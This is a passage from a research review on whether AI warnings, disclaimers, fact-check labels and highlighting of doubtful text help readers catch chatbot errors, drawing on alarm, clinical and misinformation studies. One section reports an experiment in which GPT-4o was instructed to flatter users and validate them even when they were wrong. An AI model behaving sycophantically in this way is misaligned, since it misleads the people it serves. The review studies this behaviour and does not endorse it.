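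Say a check takes two minutes and acting on a false claim wastes an hour. The reader should check any claim with more than a 2/60, or 3.3%, chance of being false. In the first example that includes the flagged claims, at 30%, and excludes the unflagged ones, at 1.2%. The total cost in minutes, counting both checks and uncaught errors, comes out as follows:

| What the reader checks | 50 false claims in 1,000 | 10 false claims in 1,000 |
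|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,000 | 600 |
| Everything | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Only flagged claims | 870 | 334 |

Following the flags takes the least total time in both columns. With the better model, the reader checks 107 claims to find 8 errors. This will feel like a waste of time, but it saves 266 minutes compared with checking nothing.

A flag helps a reader decide what to check only when the cut-off, C/L, lies between the error rates of unflagged and flagged claims. That range is 1.2% to 30% for the first model and 0.2% to 7.5% for the second. If a false claim wastes only 20 minutes, the cut-off is 10%, and a reader of the second model should ignore the flags, because even flagged claims have only a 7.5% chance of being false. If it wastes ten hours, the cut-off is 0.33%, and a reader of the first model should check every claim, because even unflagged ones have a 1.2% chance of being false.

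Checks can also fail, as the parent's did in the head-injury example. If a check finds an existing error with probability d, the condition becomes p × d × L > C. A check that catches only half of errors doubles the cut-off, so a flag justifies less effort when the claim is hard to verify than when it is easy to look up.

### False alarms and trust in unmarked items

People who work with alarms decide separately whether to act when an alarm sounds and whether to relax when it doesn't. Researchers call the first compliance and the second reliance, a narrower sense of "reliance" than in research on AI advice. In theory, compliance should depend only on how often an alarm is correct, and reliance only on how often the absence of an alarm is correct.

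Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested how people use imperfect cues by giving 60 students two seconds to spot the digit 3 in a blurred grid. Before each image, a red or green cue indicated whether the digit was there. In one condition the red cues were right 75% of the time and the green cues 90%, and participants gave the green cues no weight. When the red cues were right 95% of the time, participants did use the green cues, which were still right 90% of the time. False alarms from the red cues had reduced trust in the green cues too.

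In all four conditions, the students did worse than they would have by following the cue every time. They gave the system too little weight even when it was better than they were.

Frequent false alarms can also make people perform worse than they would with no alarm. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students steered a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group had an alarm that caught every failure but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials with no failure. This group was worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no alarm. Another group, whose alarm missed 32 of 40 failures but never sounded falsely, did better than the group with false alarms. The false-alarm group's steering suffered even when the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge, although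 there was never a failure during those silences.

Similarly, a reader of AI text who sees too many mistaken highlights might go back to checking everything, or give up on checking. Participants in both experiments found out after every trial whether they had been right, so they could learn how accurate the alarm was. Chatbot users rarely get that feedback and may never find out that most flags were mistaken. Their trust could therefore fall more slowly and match the detector's accuracy less closely.

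### Cry-wolf effects and alert fatigue at work

After too many false alarms, people may ignore true ones or respond to them late, but this cry-wolf effect does not always occur. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts warning American controllers that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. They had often redirected the aircraft before the alert came.

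Controllers can watch the aircraft on radar and judge for themselves, which probably protects them. A reader who can't tell a correct drug dose from a wrong one lacks that protection. The false-alarm problem can also be far worse than in the American centres. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African system over 11 months were false.

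Hospitals have the most experience with large numbers of software warnings. Prescribing software may warn a doctor of an allergy, a drug interaction or an unusual dose, and the doctor can override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates of 46.2% to 96.2%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reported a pooled override rate of 79.8% for drug-interaction alerts.

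People often cite such figures as evidence of alert fatigue, meaning that clinicians have stopped paying proper attention. But an override can be the right decision. A doctor may dismiss an allergy alert because the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. For drug-interaction alerts alone, the range was 0% to 95%, so some hospitals' doctors were dismissing useless warnings while others were dismissing ones that mattered. (Differences in how the studies judged appropriateness may explain part of that range.)

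Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They argue that fatigue would lead clinicians to override all kinds of alerts at similar rates. High rates for one kind may instead mean that those alerts are badly designed or that clinicians misjudge their importance. They propose measuring fatigue as a large and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. Similarly, an AI company that counted only how often users dismissed its flags couldn't tell a careless user from one who had noticed that most flags were wrong.

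There is better evidence that the number of alerts matters. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about vaccines, screening and other recommended care. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

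Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to an alert as it becomes familiar. They followed six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in response. This suggests the problem is overload, so showing fewer flags should help more than redesigning them to look new. But the study was observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

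Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a week is unlikely to build up this kind of fatigue. The clinical evidence applies better to a lawyer or editor who reviews AI drafts all day. At the rates in the first example, a draft with 200 claims would have 27 flags, 19 of them mistaken, and the reviewer could reasonably start to skim the flags.

### What readers infer from unmarked text

Flags also affect belief in the text around them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false news headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants who saw no labels rated the accuracy of false headlines at 0.220 on average. Labeling lowered this average to 0.187 for the false headlines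 that carried the label and raised it to 0.229 for those that didn't.

This small increase is the implied truth effect, in which people take the lack of a warning as a sign that someone has checked the item and found it accurate. The increase was about a third the size of the warning's own effect. The ratio was the same in a second experiment, with 1,568 people. This one used a bold red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, and participants answered a question about sharing instead of accuracy. The figures below are the percentages of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

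| | No stamps in the experiment | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline with a "FALSE" stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |

A "FALSE" stamp cut sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, while leaving a false headline unstamped when others were stamped raised sharing of it by 6.4 points, an increase known as the implied truth effect. On these figures, stamping increases the overall sharing of false headlines if it reaches fewer than about 32% of them. Pennycook and colleagues put the break-even point at a third, though they expect the implied truth effect to be smaller where people believe most items are unchecked.

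The right-hand column shows a remedy. Fact-checkers can stamp checked true headlines as "TRUE", so that a missing stamp clearly means "unchecked". Participants were then less likely to share unstamped false headlines than if there had been no stamps at all. The share who thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38.3% to 16.0%. However, participants also became less willing to share unstamped true headlines.

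Pennycook and colleagues show with a Bayesian model that a reasonable person should believe unmarked headlines somewhat more, whatever their starting beliefs about them. In the chatbot example, the absence of a flag lowers the chance of an error from 5% to 1.2%. But it is a mistake to treat 1.2% as zero, or to apply it to errors the detector is likely to miss, such as self-consistent errors and omissions. A reader reassured by unmarked text would be worse off on those errors than without any flagging.

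This effect is also the opposite of the one in the alarm experiments, where false alarms led people to distrust the absence of a warning. Fact-checkers rarely label true stories as false, but automatic detectors often do, so it is hard to predict whether a noisy highlighter would make readers trust unmarked sentences too much or too little. Pennycook and colleagues tested political headlines and asked about hypothetical sharing, so their percentages are weak evidence of how large the effect would be inside a chatbot's answer. The remedy could carry over more easily, since an interface with source checking could mark supported sentences as well as contradicted ones and show the rest as unchecked.

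### Labels from fact-checkers

Labels work when the verdicts are accurate and cover most of the false items. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, who saw true and false news posts either without labels or with labels on a high proportion of the false ones. According to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), the labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% on average and the intention to share them by 24.7%. Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

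A warning can therefore change the minds of people who doubt its source, which is encouraging for AI companies whose users may not trust them to judge their own products. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, too, labels did not backfire on headlines that suited a person's politics, and they worked better on those than on headlines that favoured the other side.

These labels differ from automatic flags in two ways that should make them more effective. First, a label is nearly always correct because a professional fact-checker has investigated the story, whereas a detector's flag may be correct 30% of the time. A reader who lowered their belief as much for a weak flag as for a fact-checker's verdict would reject many true claims. Second, the experiments labelled most of the false posts, which left little room for an implied truth effect. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes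 the evidence comparing different sources as mixed, so it is also unclear how much the source of a label matters.

### Wrong verdicts from an AI fact-checker

None of the studies above used AI to decide what to flag. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, did. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw no fact checks, some saw ChatGPT 3.5's assessment under every headline, some could open that assessment with a button, and some saw fact checks by people. ChatGPT's verdicts were as follows:

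| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 | 13% |
| False | 4 | 18 | 82% |

ChatGPT labeled 90% of false headlines as false, but it also gave that label to 20% of true ones. Its "false" verdicts were correct 82% of the time, partly because half the headlines were false. If only one in 20 had been false, the same error rates would have made those verdicts correct just 19% of the time.

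Even with the favourable mix, the AI's assessments did not improve discernment, the difference between the shares of true and false headlines that people believed. Discernment fell by 4.5 percentage points when participants always saw the assessments, a change that could easily be chance. Fact checks by people raised it by 18 points, but other differences between the checks could explain part of that gap. The human fact checks gave clear verdicts and discussed the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT was unsure about most of the true headlines. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the human fact-check data a year later.

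Two harmful effects don't show up in the average. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, the share of people who believed it fell by 12.8 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points. When it correctly called a headline false, belief did not fall significantly.

The rise after "unsure" is bad for a reader's judgement of those headlines, but it makes some statistical sense. ChatGPT was unsure about 15 headlines, 13 of which were true, so in this set "unsure" was a sign of truth. Participants may have picked up on that pattern, or "unsure" may have seemed mild next to so many "false" verdicts. The label was meant to encourage caution but had the opposite effect. This result rests on only two false headlines, so it is much less secure than the result for true headlines marked false.

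Letting people choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessments did not help either. Those who opened the assessment of a false headline were more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't, even when the assessment correctly called it false. Reading the assessment may not have caused the belief, because participants chose which ones to open. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many had already made up their minds and wanted confirmation or to see whether the AI was wrong.

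A current model with web search would make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT 3.5 and be unsure less often. But how people react to a wrong verdict may not depend much on which model produced it, and greater accuracy could make them more likely to accept the remaining mistakes. The experiment is closer to a chatbot's flags than the studies of human fact-checkers are, but people were still judging news headlines, which they could weigh against their own politics and general knowledge. Villavicencio and colleagues' highlighting interface instead marked the AI's own text.

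## Do general warnings change what people do?

A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears beside both correct and incorrect answers. In the formula from the previous section, s and f both equal 1, so the notice doesn't change the odds that a particular claim is false. It can still help if it leads readers to check more carefully, but only with errors they are able to find themselves.

### Effects on belief

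The most favourable evidence comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). In this experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct, a slightly false and a badly false answer to each of 54 general questions. The later swallowed-gum study used the same three kinds of answers. For example, one question asked what colour the Sun is in space. The correct answer was white, the slightly false one was pale violet, and the badly false one was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies were hiding this.

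Each of the 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 to 5. For about half of the participants, every answer carried the notice "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", which resembled ChatGPT's own notice in 2023. The average ratings were as follows:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
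| Slightly false answers | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Badly false answers | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in both slightly false and badly false answers but did not change belief in correct ones, so participants got better at telling true answers from false ones. The effects were small, at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's ratings typically differ from the average.) The share of slightly false answers that participants recognised as false rose from 25% to 32%, so people who saw the warning still missed about two-thirds of them. For badly false answers, the share rose from 48% to 57%.

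The larger effect on absurd answers fits the idea that warnings work by making people examine answers more closely. But the experiment's setup favoured the warning, because participants were asked to rate accuracy and two-thirds of the answers were false. Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer, which is closer to ordinary behaviour. With the warning, they disliked 31% of answers instead of 27%, but liking and sharing did not change significantly.

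A German experiment from October 2023 found that a general warning had almost no effect, though the experiment was unlikely to find a benefit. 508 adults read a chat in which a fictional chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some also saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and possibly of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. People who saw the notice rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

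Every answer in that chat was correct. A good warning should leave belief in correct answers unchanged, as the one in Nahar and colleagues' experiment did, so the German result is not evidence against warnings. It is more useful as evidence about attention, because 55% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered getting information about the data sources. Excluding them did not reveal an effect, though, so inattention doesn't fully explain the result.

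### Effects on decisions

People may rate an answer as less accurate and still follow it. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other, and the student could switch. Students who also saw ChatGPT's standard warning switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

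The word "fail" in the title overstates this result. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. From a baseline of 15.3%, the true switching rate with a warning could be roughly 8% to 32%, so the experiment could have missed a large effect in either direction. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so switching was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and the switching rate doesn't measure overreliance.

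The students also already relied little on ChatGPT, so the warning could not reduce their reliance much. They gave its advice about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier research. Kiyak and colleagues suggest that the students' trust was already near its minimum. If so, the result may not apply to people who trust chatbots more. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't. This hints that the warning made students think, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

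Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same ChatGPT notice on a text meant to mislead. Their first experiment divided 603 Americans into six groups. Five groups read a one-sided article, written mostly by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. One of these five saw the notice after the article. All six groups then rated their agreement with statements about the theory.

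The article shifted people's views, and the notice had no measurable effect on that shift. In a Bayesian test, the data were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one. This is better evidence of failure than the medical experiment provides. But Spearing and colleagues chose the topic because most people have heard of it without knowing much about it. Readers who took the notice seriously knew too little to find the weak points easily, and they saw it only after reading the whole argument.

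### Right advice, wrong advice and a disclaimer

None of these three experiments could show whether a warning helps people follow good advice and reject bad advice. The sunscreen answers were all correct, the economics article was misleading throughout, and the medical cases had no single right answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave participants both good and bad advice.

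In the experiment, 400 Americans each worked on four problems. Two were difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. For the other two, participants estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a photograph of a jar. On each problem, they answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The LSAT advice was right half the time, and the jar advice ranged from far too low to far too high. Participants earned a small bonus for correct answers at both stages.

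One group got plain advice, with a recommendation and an explanation. A second group got the same text with a disclaimer at the end, beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw red and pink highlighting on the tokens that the model had given a low probability (below about 37% for red and 61% for pink). The fourth group got an "implicit answer", which contained the reasoning but not the conclusion, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves.

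Bo and colleagues left out cases where the first answer already agreed with the advice, since nobody can tell whether such a person relied on it. For the rest, they calculated how often people switched to right advice and how often they switched to wrong advice. Dividing the first share by the second gives the appropriate reliance ratio. A ratio of 1 means that people followed right and wrong advice equally often. On the LSAT questions, the results were:

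| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

People followed wrong advice less often with all three interventions, though the drop for the disclaimer was only borderline significant. They also seemed to follow right advice less often with highlighting and implicit answers, but those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio.

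The ratio can rise even when people reject more good advice, so it is an incomplete measure of success. If 80 of every 100 pieces of conflicting advice were right and people reacted at the rates in the table, the plain-advice group would handle 62 of the 100 appropriately and the disclaimer group 68. The highlighting group would handle only 54, despite having a better ratio than the plain-advice group. Highlighting made people more cautious in general, and with a mostly accurate model, the extra good advice they reject outweighs the extra bad advice they avoid.

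The evidence for the disclaimer is also thin. It comes from two LSAT questions, and the p-value of 0.04 is the only one below 0.05 among twelve comparisons of the ratio (three interventions, each compared once on the LSAT and three times on the jars, using different definitions of following advice). One such result could easily be luck. The disclaimer also did not significantly raise final scores. Across all groups, accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if participants had ended with the right answer whenever either their first answer or the model's advice was right.

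#### The jar estimates

With numbers, people can follow advice partway. Bo and colleagues measured this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 300, is advised 500 and settles on 400 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The table below shows how often participants followed advice that would have improved their estimate and, after the slash, advice that would not have. It uses three definitions of following, from any movement towards the advice to adopting it almost entirely.

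| Group | Moved at all | Moved more than halfway | Moved almost all the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 91% / 85% | 80% / 61% | 47% / 32% |
| Disclaimer | 91% / 78% | 74% / 53% | 39% / 21% |
| Highlighting | 93% / 77% | 80% / 58% | 30% / 23% |
| Implicit answer | 67% / 57% | 45% / 45% | 34% / 33% |

No intervention significantly improved the ratio under any definition. The disclaimer made people less likely to adopt unhelpful advice in full (21% compared with 32%), but highlighting made them less likely to adopt helpful advice in full (30% compared with 47%). People given implicit answers often ignored the advice, perhaps because the bonus seemed too small to justify finishing the calculation.

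Bo and colleagues suggest that the long, detailed jar advice may have led some people to accept it as a shortcut and others to disregard it. The result may also have been weaker because careful thought helps less with jars. A participant who doubts an LSAT argument can reread the question and look for the flaw, but nobody can count beans hidden behind other beans.

The experiment's design limits how far its results apply to ordinary chatbot use. Participants were told not to consult other sources, so they could only "verify this information" by thinking again. They had also answered every question themselves before seeing the advice. People who ask a chatbot first have no answer of their own to compare with the advice, so a disclaimer may help them less.

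The effects on confidence were less encouraging. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about the advice than when they made the right one. The disclaimer group did somewhat better, in that confidence among those who followed the advice rose less when the advice was wrong. The disclaimer took little extra time to read, but people spent significantly longer on advice with highlighting or an implicit answer.

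### Students with an unreliable tutor

An experiment in a university course gives some support to the LSAT result. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 Canadian computer science students a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment that counted as a bonus towards their grade, so the students had a reason to care about the answer. The students first answered a hard database question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For some of them, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to double-check, worded a little differently each time.

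The tutor handled this question badly. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after consulting it, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Students who got reminders lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others. The difference is about 0.27 standard deviations, similar to the Sun experiment's effects on belief, but it was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Students with reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22. Bo and colleagues think these students may have been adding more of their own explanations and details.

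Because the tutor's help did more harm than good on this question, the experiment can't show whether the reminders would also have put students off good advice. The students' comments suggest a further problem with asking users to verify answers, since many wanted the tutor to be reliable or to cite the course material so that they could check its answers easily. One student wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility "and not on me".

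### Lower trust without less influence

Spearing and colleagues also tested a warning that was longer and more explicit than the short notices. In the first experiment, one group read a 174-word passage about why AI-generated text can be biased or false before they read the article. Their trust in AI-generated information fell, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had read no such passage.

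In the second experiment, with 620 people, the article contained invented evidence, such as a fictional professor whose research had linked tax incentives to a 30% increase in innovation. A longer passage before the article accurately warned that AI tools make up statistics, quotes and studies, and may attach them to experts who don't exist. Trust fell again, and the article's influence fell by 0.25 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A 77-word correction after the article worked better, reducing its influence by 0.36 standard deviations. The correction explained that the evidence was largely incorrect and outlined the main criticisms of the theory. People who got both the warning and the correction gave answers not significantly different from those of people who had never read the misleading part.

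The difference between advance explanations and corrections was not significant, so these results don't establish that the former fail and the latter work. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* cites a review of studies which found that brief advance explanations reduce the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. The 0.25 from the second experiment falls within that range, and with only about 100 people per group, a real effect of that size would reach significance less than half the time. The correction is also a flag rather than a general warning, because someone has to check the article before writing a correction.

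In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on a different fault, sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Most had a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest banner was "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger one included the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

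The two stronger banners lowered several measures of trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. People also found the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But neither banner significantly changed how strongly people believed they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The paper's title overstates the contrast. The stronger banners lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not far from the 0.11 for objectivity. The confidence intervals include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20, so the effect could be as large as the one on trust. The lack of effect is clearer for repairing the relationship, where the estimates were 0.06 and −0.01.

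Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. Flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the banners did not change those feelings. People may accept that a chatbot flatters others while doubting that it has swayed them. A label might even make users wrongly feel they understand the system, which can increase reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings about hallucinations have the same limits. There is some reason to expect a difference, since a user can look up a doubtful date, unlike the question of who was right in a quarrel with a friend.

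### Labels that only identify AI

In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the mildest banner, which only identified the chatbot as AI, had no detectable effect on any measure. Spearing and colleagues showed people the same economics article, credited to ChatGPT for some and to a human author, "Alex Kennedy", for others. In both experiments, the byline made no significant difference to the article's influence.

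Other experiments did find effects, but they were not useful, because people also trusted accurate content less when it was attributed to AI. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people rated headlines as less accurate, and were less willing to share them, when a label attributed them to AI, whether the headlines were true or false. In a follow-up to the German sunscreen experiment, 1,059 people read the same correct advice, attributed to either a chatbot or a scientist. They rated its credibility at 4.96 out of 7 for the chatbot and 5.38 for the scientist, though part of that gap may reflect respect for the scientist rather than doubts about AI.

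The effect of a warning also depends on its wording and audience. Spearing and colleagues describe a study in which Kreps and colleagues tested a notice that an article might contain misleading and AI-generated content. Among Democrats, the notice lowered the credibility of a story that suited their politics but not of one that didn't, and the pattern was reversed among Republicans. Tech Policy Press reports that the effects of labels vary widely with their design, timing and source, and that a badly designed label can backfire.

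### Why general warnings do so little

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that reducing reliance on hallucinations probably depends less on warning people that errors are possible than on showing them which content is risky and making it feasible to check. They describe the effects of general warnings as weak and mixed. "Mixed" seems a fairer description than "weak" of whether warnings work at all. Blanchard and colleagues rely heavily on the study of medical students and on Spearing and colleagues' experiments, and their table of studies omits the more favourable Sun and classroom experiments. Where warnings did help, though, the gains were small.

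They also treat Bo and colleagues' LSAT and jar experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but the disclaimer results suggest almost the reverse. On the LSAT questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed wrong advice less often but did not rate ChatGPT's advice as significantly less accurate overall. The sycophancy experiment, which is also missing from the table, fits their interpretation better.

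One explanation for the weak effects is habituation, meaning that people stop noticing a message that is always there. Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to work best for new or occasional users, and suggest inserting them less predictably or only where errors are common. Each experiment lasted only one short session, so habituation during the session can't explain the weak results. Participants could have arrived already used to ChatGPT's notice, which both the medical students and the economics readers saw, but the notice in the Sun experiment was similar and still had an effect. None of these experiments followed people for weeks or months, so it is unknown how quickly a warning's initial effect would fade.

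Vagueness doesn't seem to be the main reason warnings fail to change decisions. The long passages about AI's faults and the stronger sycophancy banners lowered trust but had little or no effect on people's conclusions. Meanwhile, some quite vague notices worked in the Sun experiment and on the LSAT questions. Adding detail about why AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to change what people decide.

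The explanation that best fits these results is that general warnings don't help readers find the error. Warnings helped most when a careful reader could find the error unaided, as with a neon green Sun or a flawed LSAT argument. They did little for readers of an economics article who lacked the knowledge to dispute it. A correction that supplied the missing criticism helped those readers more. This pattern comes from a handful of experiments that differ in many other ways, and only the Sun experiment, which used two degrees of falsehood, varied how easy the errors were to find while keeping everything else the same.

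### Warnings about known weak spots

If developers know which kinds of content a system gets wrong, they can warn readers about likely errors without anyone checking each answer. For example, they might warn that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings with 225 people on three classification tasks: spotting fake reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds.

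Each participant classified 30 items. Some worked alone, and some had help from an AI system and were told it was 90% accurate. A third group had the same help, and on 10 of the 30 items they also saw the system's accuracy for that kind of item. Those 10 items were of two kinds on which the system did much worse than usual.

The descriptions could improve results in two ways. People corrected the system's mistakes on the items with a description, and they relied on the system more for the other items. The second effect resembles the implied truth effect in the headline experiments, but here it helped because the system really was more reliable on the unmarked items. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not change significantly, which is another case of people acting differently without reporting a different opinion of the system.

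Blanchard and colleagues summarise this as an improvement across three domains, but Cabrera and colleagues are more cautious. They found that the benefits varied by task, depending on whether people could already see that the system was wrong and whether they could supply the right answer once they knew. Each task had only 25 people per group. Cabrera and colleagues advise designers to keep descriptions short and to make clear what the user should do instead of following the system. They also advise describing only common or serious failures, partly to avoid alert fatigue.

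A chatbot is a harder case than a bird classifier because its answers don't fall into a fixed set of categories. Software would have to recognise when an answer contains, say, a court citation or a drug dose. The developer would also need up-to-date error rates for each kind of content, since a new model may have different weaknesses. Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that compared error-prone content with safer content under otherwise equal conditions, so it is not known how much more carefully people would read the risky parts. The benefit would probably depend on what the reader can do next. A lawyer warned about a court citation can look up the case, but a patient warned that treatment plans often leave out necessary tests still doesn't know which test is missing.

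## Does highlighting doubtful passages help people find errors?

Unlike a general warning, highlighting shows readers which part of an answer may be wrong, so it could help them catch errors they would otherwise miss. In the most favourable experiment, coloured marks doubled the share of people who reached the right answer despite a mistake by the AI. But other experiments found no benefit, and in one of them people who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often but were no more accurate.

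### A wrong figure in a car comparison

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, had people choose vehicles for a delivery business. In each pair of SUVs, the better choice was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every question had a right answer. (The results first appeared in 2023, as *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*.)

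In the first experiment, 90 Americans used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. The AI tool cut the average time per question from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and its users chose about as well as search engine users on the first four pairs of cars. The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the tool tended to report the cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. This made the roomier car look smaller. Only 47% of the AI tool's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again, and the two groups rated their results as about equally reliable.

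The second experiment had 120 participants, who all used an AI tool. This one ran on GPT-3, which gave the researchers access to its token probabilities. One group saw plain text. Another saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. A third saw the same red marks plus green on the other measurements. The tool was likely to make its mistake on the last of three pairs, with these results:

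| What participants saw | Chose the right car |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red marks only | 53% |
| Red and green marks | 58% |

Both groups with marks did significantly better than the plain-text group. With groups of about 40, the extra five points with green marks are too few to show that green helps.

The marks worked by getting people to ask a follow-up question. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at participants who had asked for the whole comparison in one question. In the plain-text group, 2 of 19 followed up when the answer was right, and 2 of 19 when it was wrong. With marks, 5 of 24 followed up on a right answer and 15 of 31 on a wrong one. The marks therefore increased checking mainly when the answer was wrong, as a good flag should. They did not significantly change ratings of the tool's reliability.

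The set-up strongly favored highlighting, though. The researchers gave the tool the true measurements for every question except the first one about the last pair, so the red marks fell mostly on wrong figures, and asking again produced the right ones. An ordinary chatbot might repeat the false figure. If it also gave that figure a high probability, no red mark would prompt the user to ask again. Even under the study's conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw the marks chose the wrong car.

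### Improbable code and code that needs changing

A token can be improbable without being wrong, so it might be better to choose which tokens to highlight by some other measure. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested two kinds of highlighting on 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer repaired three short pieces of faulty code written by Codex, an OpenAI model. One piece had no highlighting, one had highlights on the least probable tokens, and one had highlights on the tokens that a programmer was most likely to change.

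To find the likely changes, the researchers asked nine other programmers to fix the code, six to each piece. They then marked every token that at least four of the six had edited. They set the threshold for improbable tokens so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text, a little over 200 characters across the three pieces.

One piece of code was supposed to convert a number to base 7 but added an extra zero to every result. The likely-edit marks covered only that zero. The probability marks covered words such as "class", "if", "else" and "return", where the code was correct but could have continued in several ways.

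| | No marks | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
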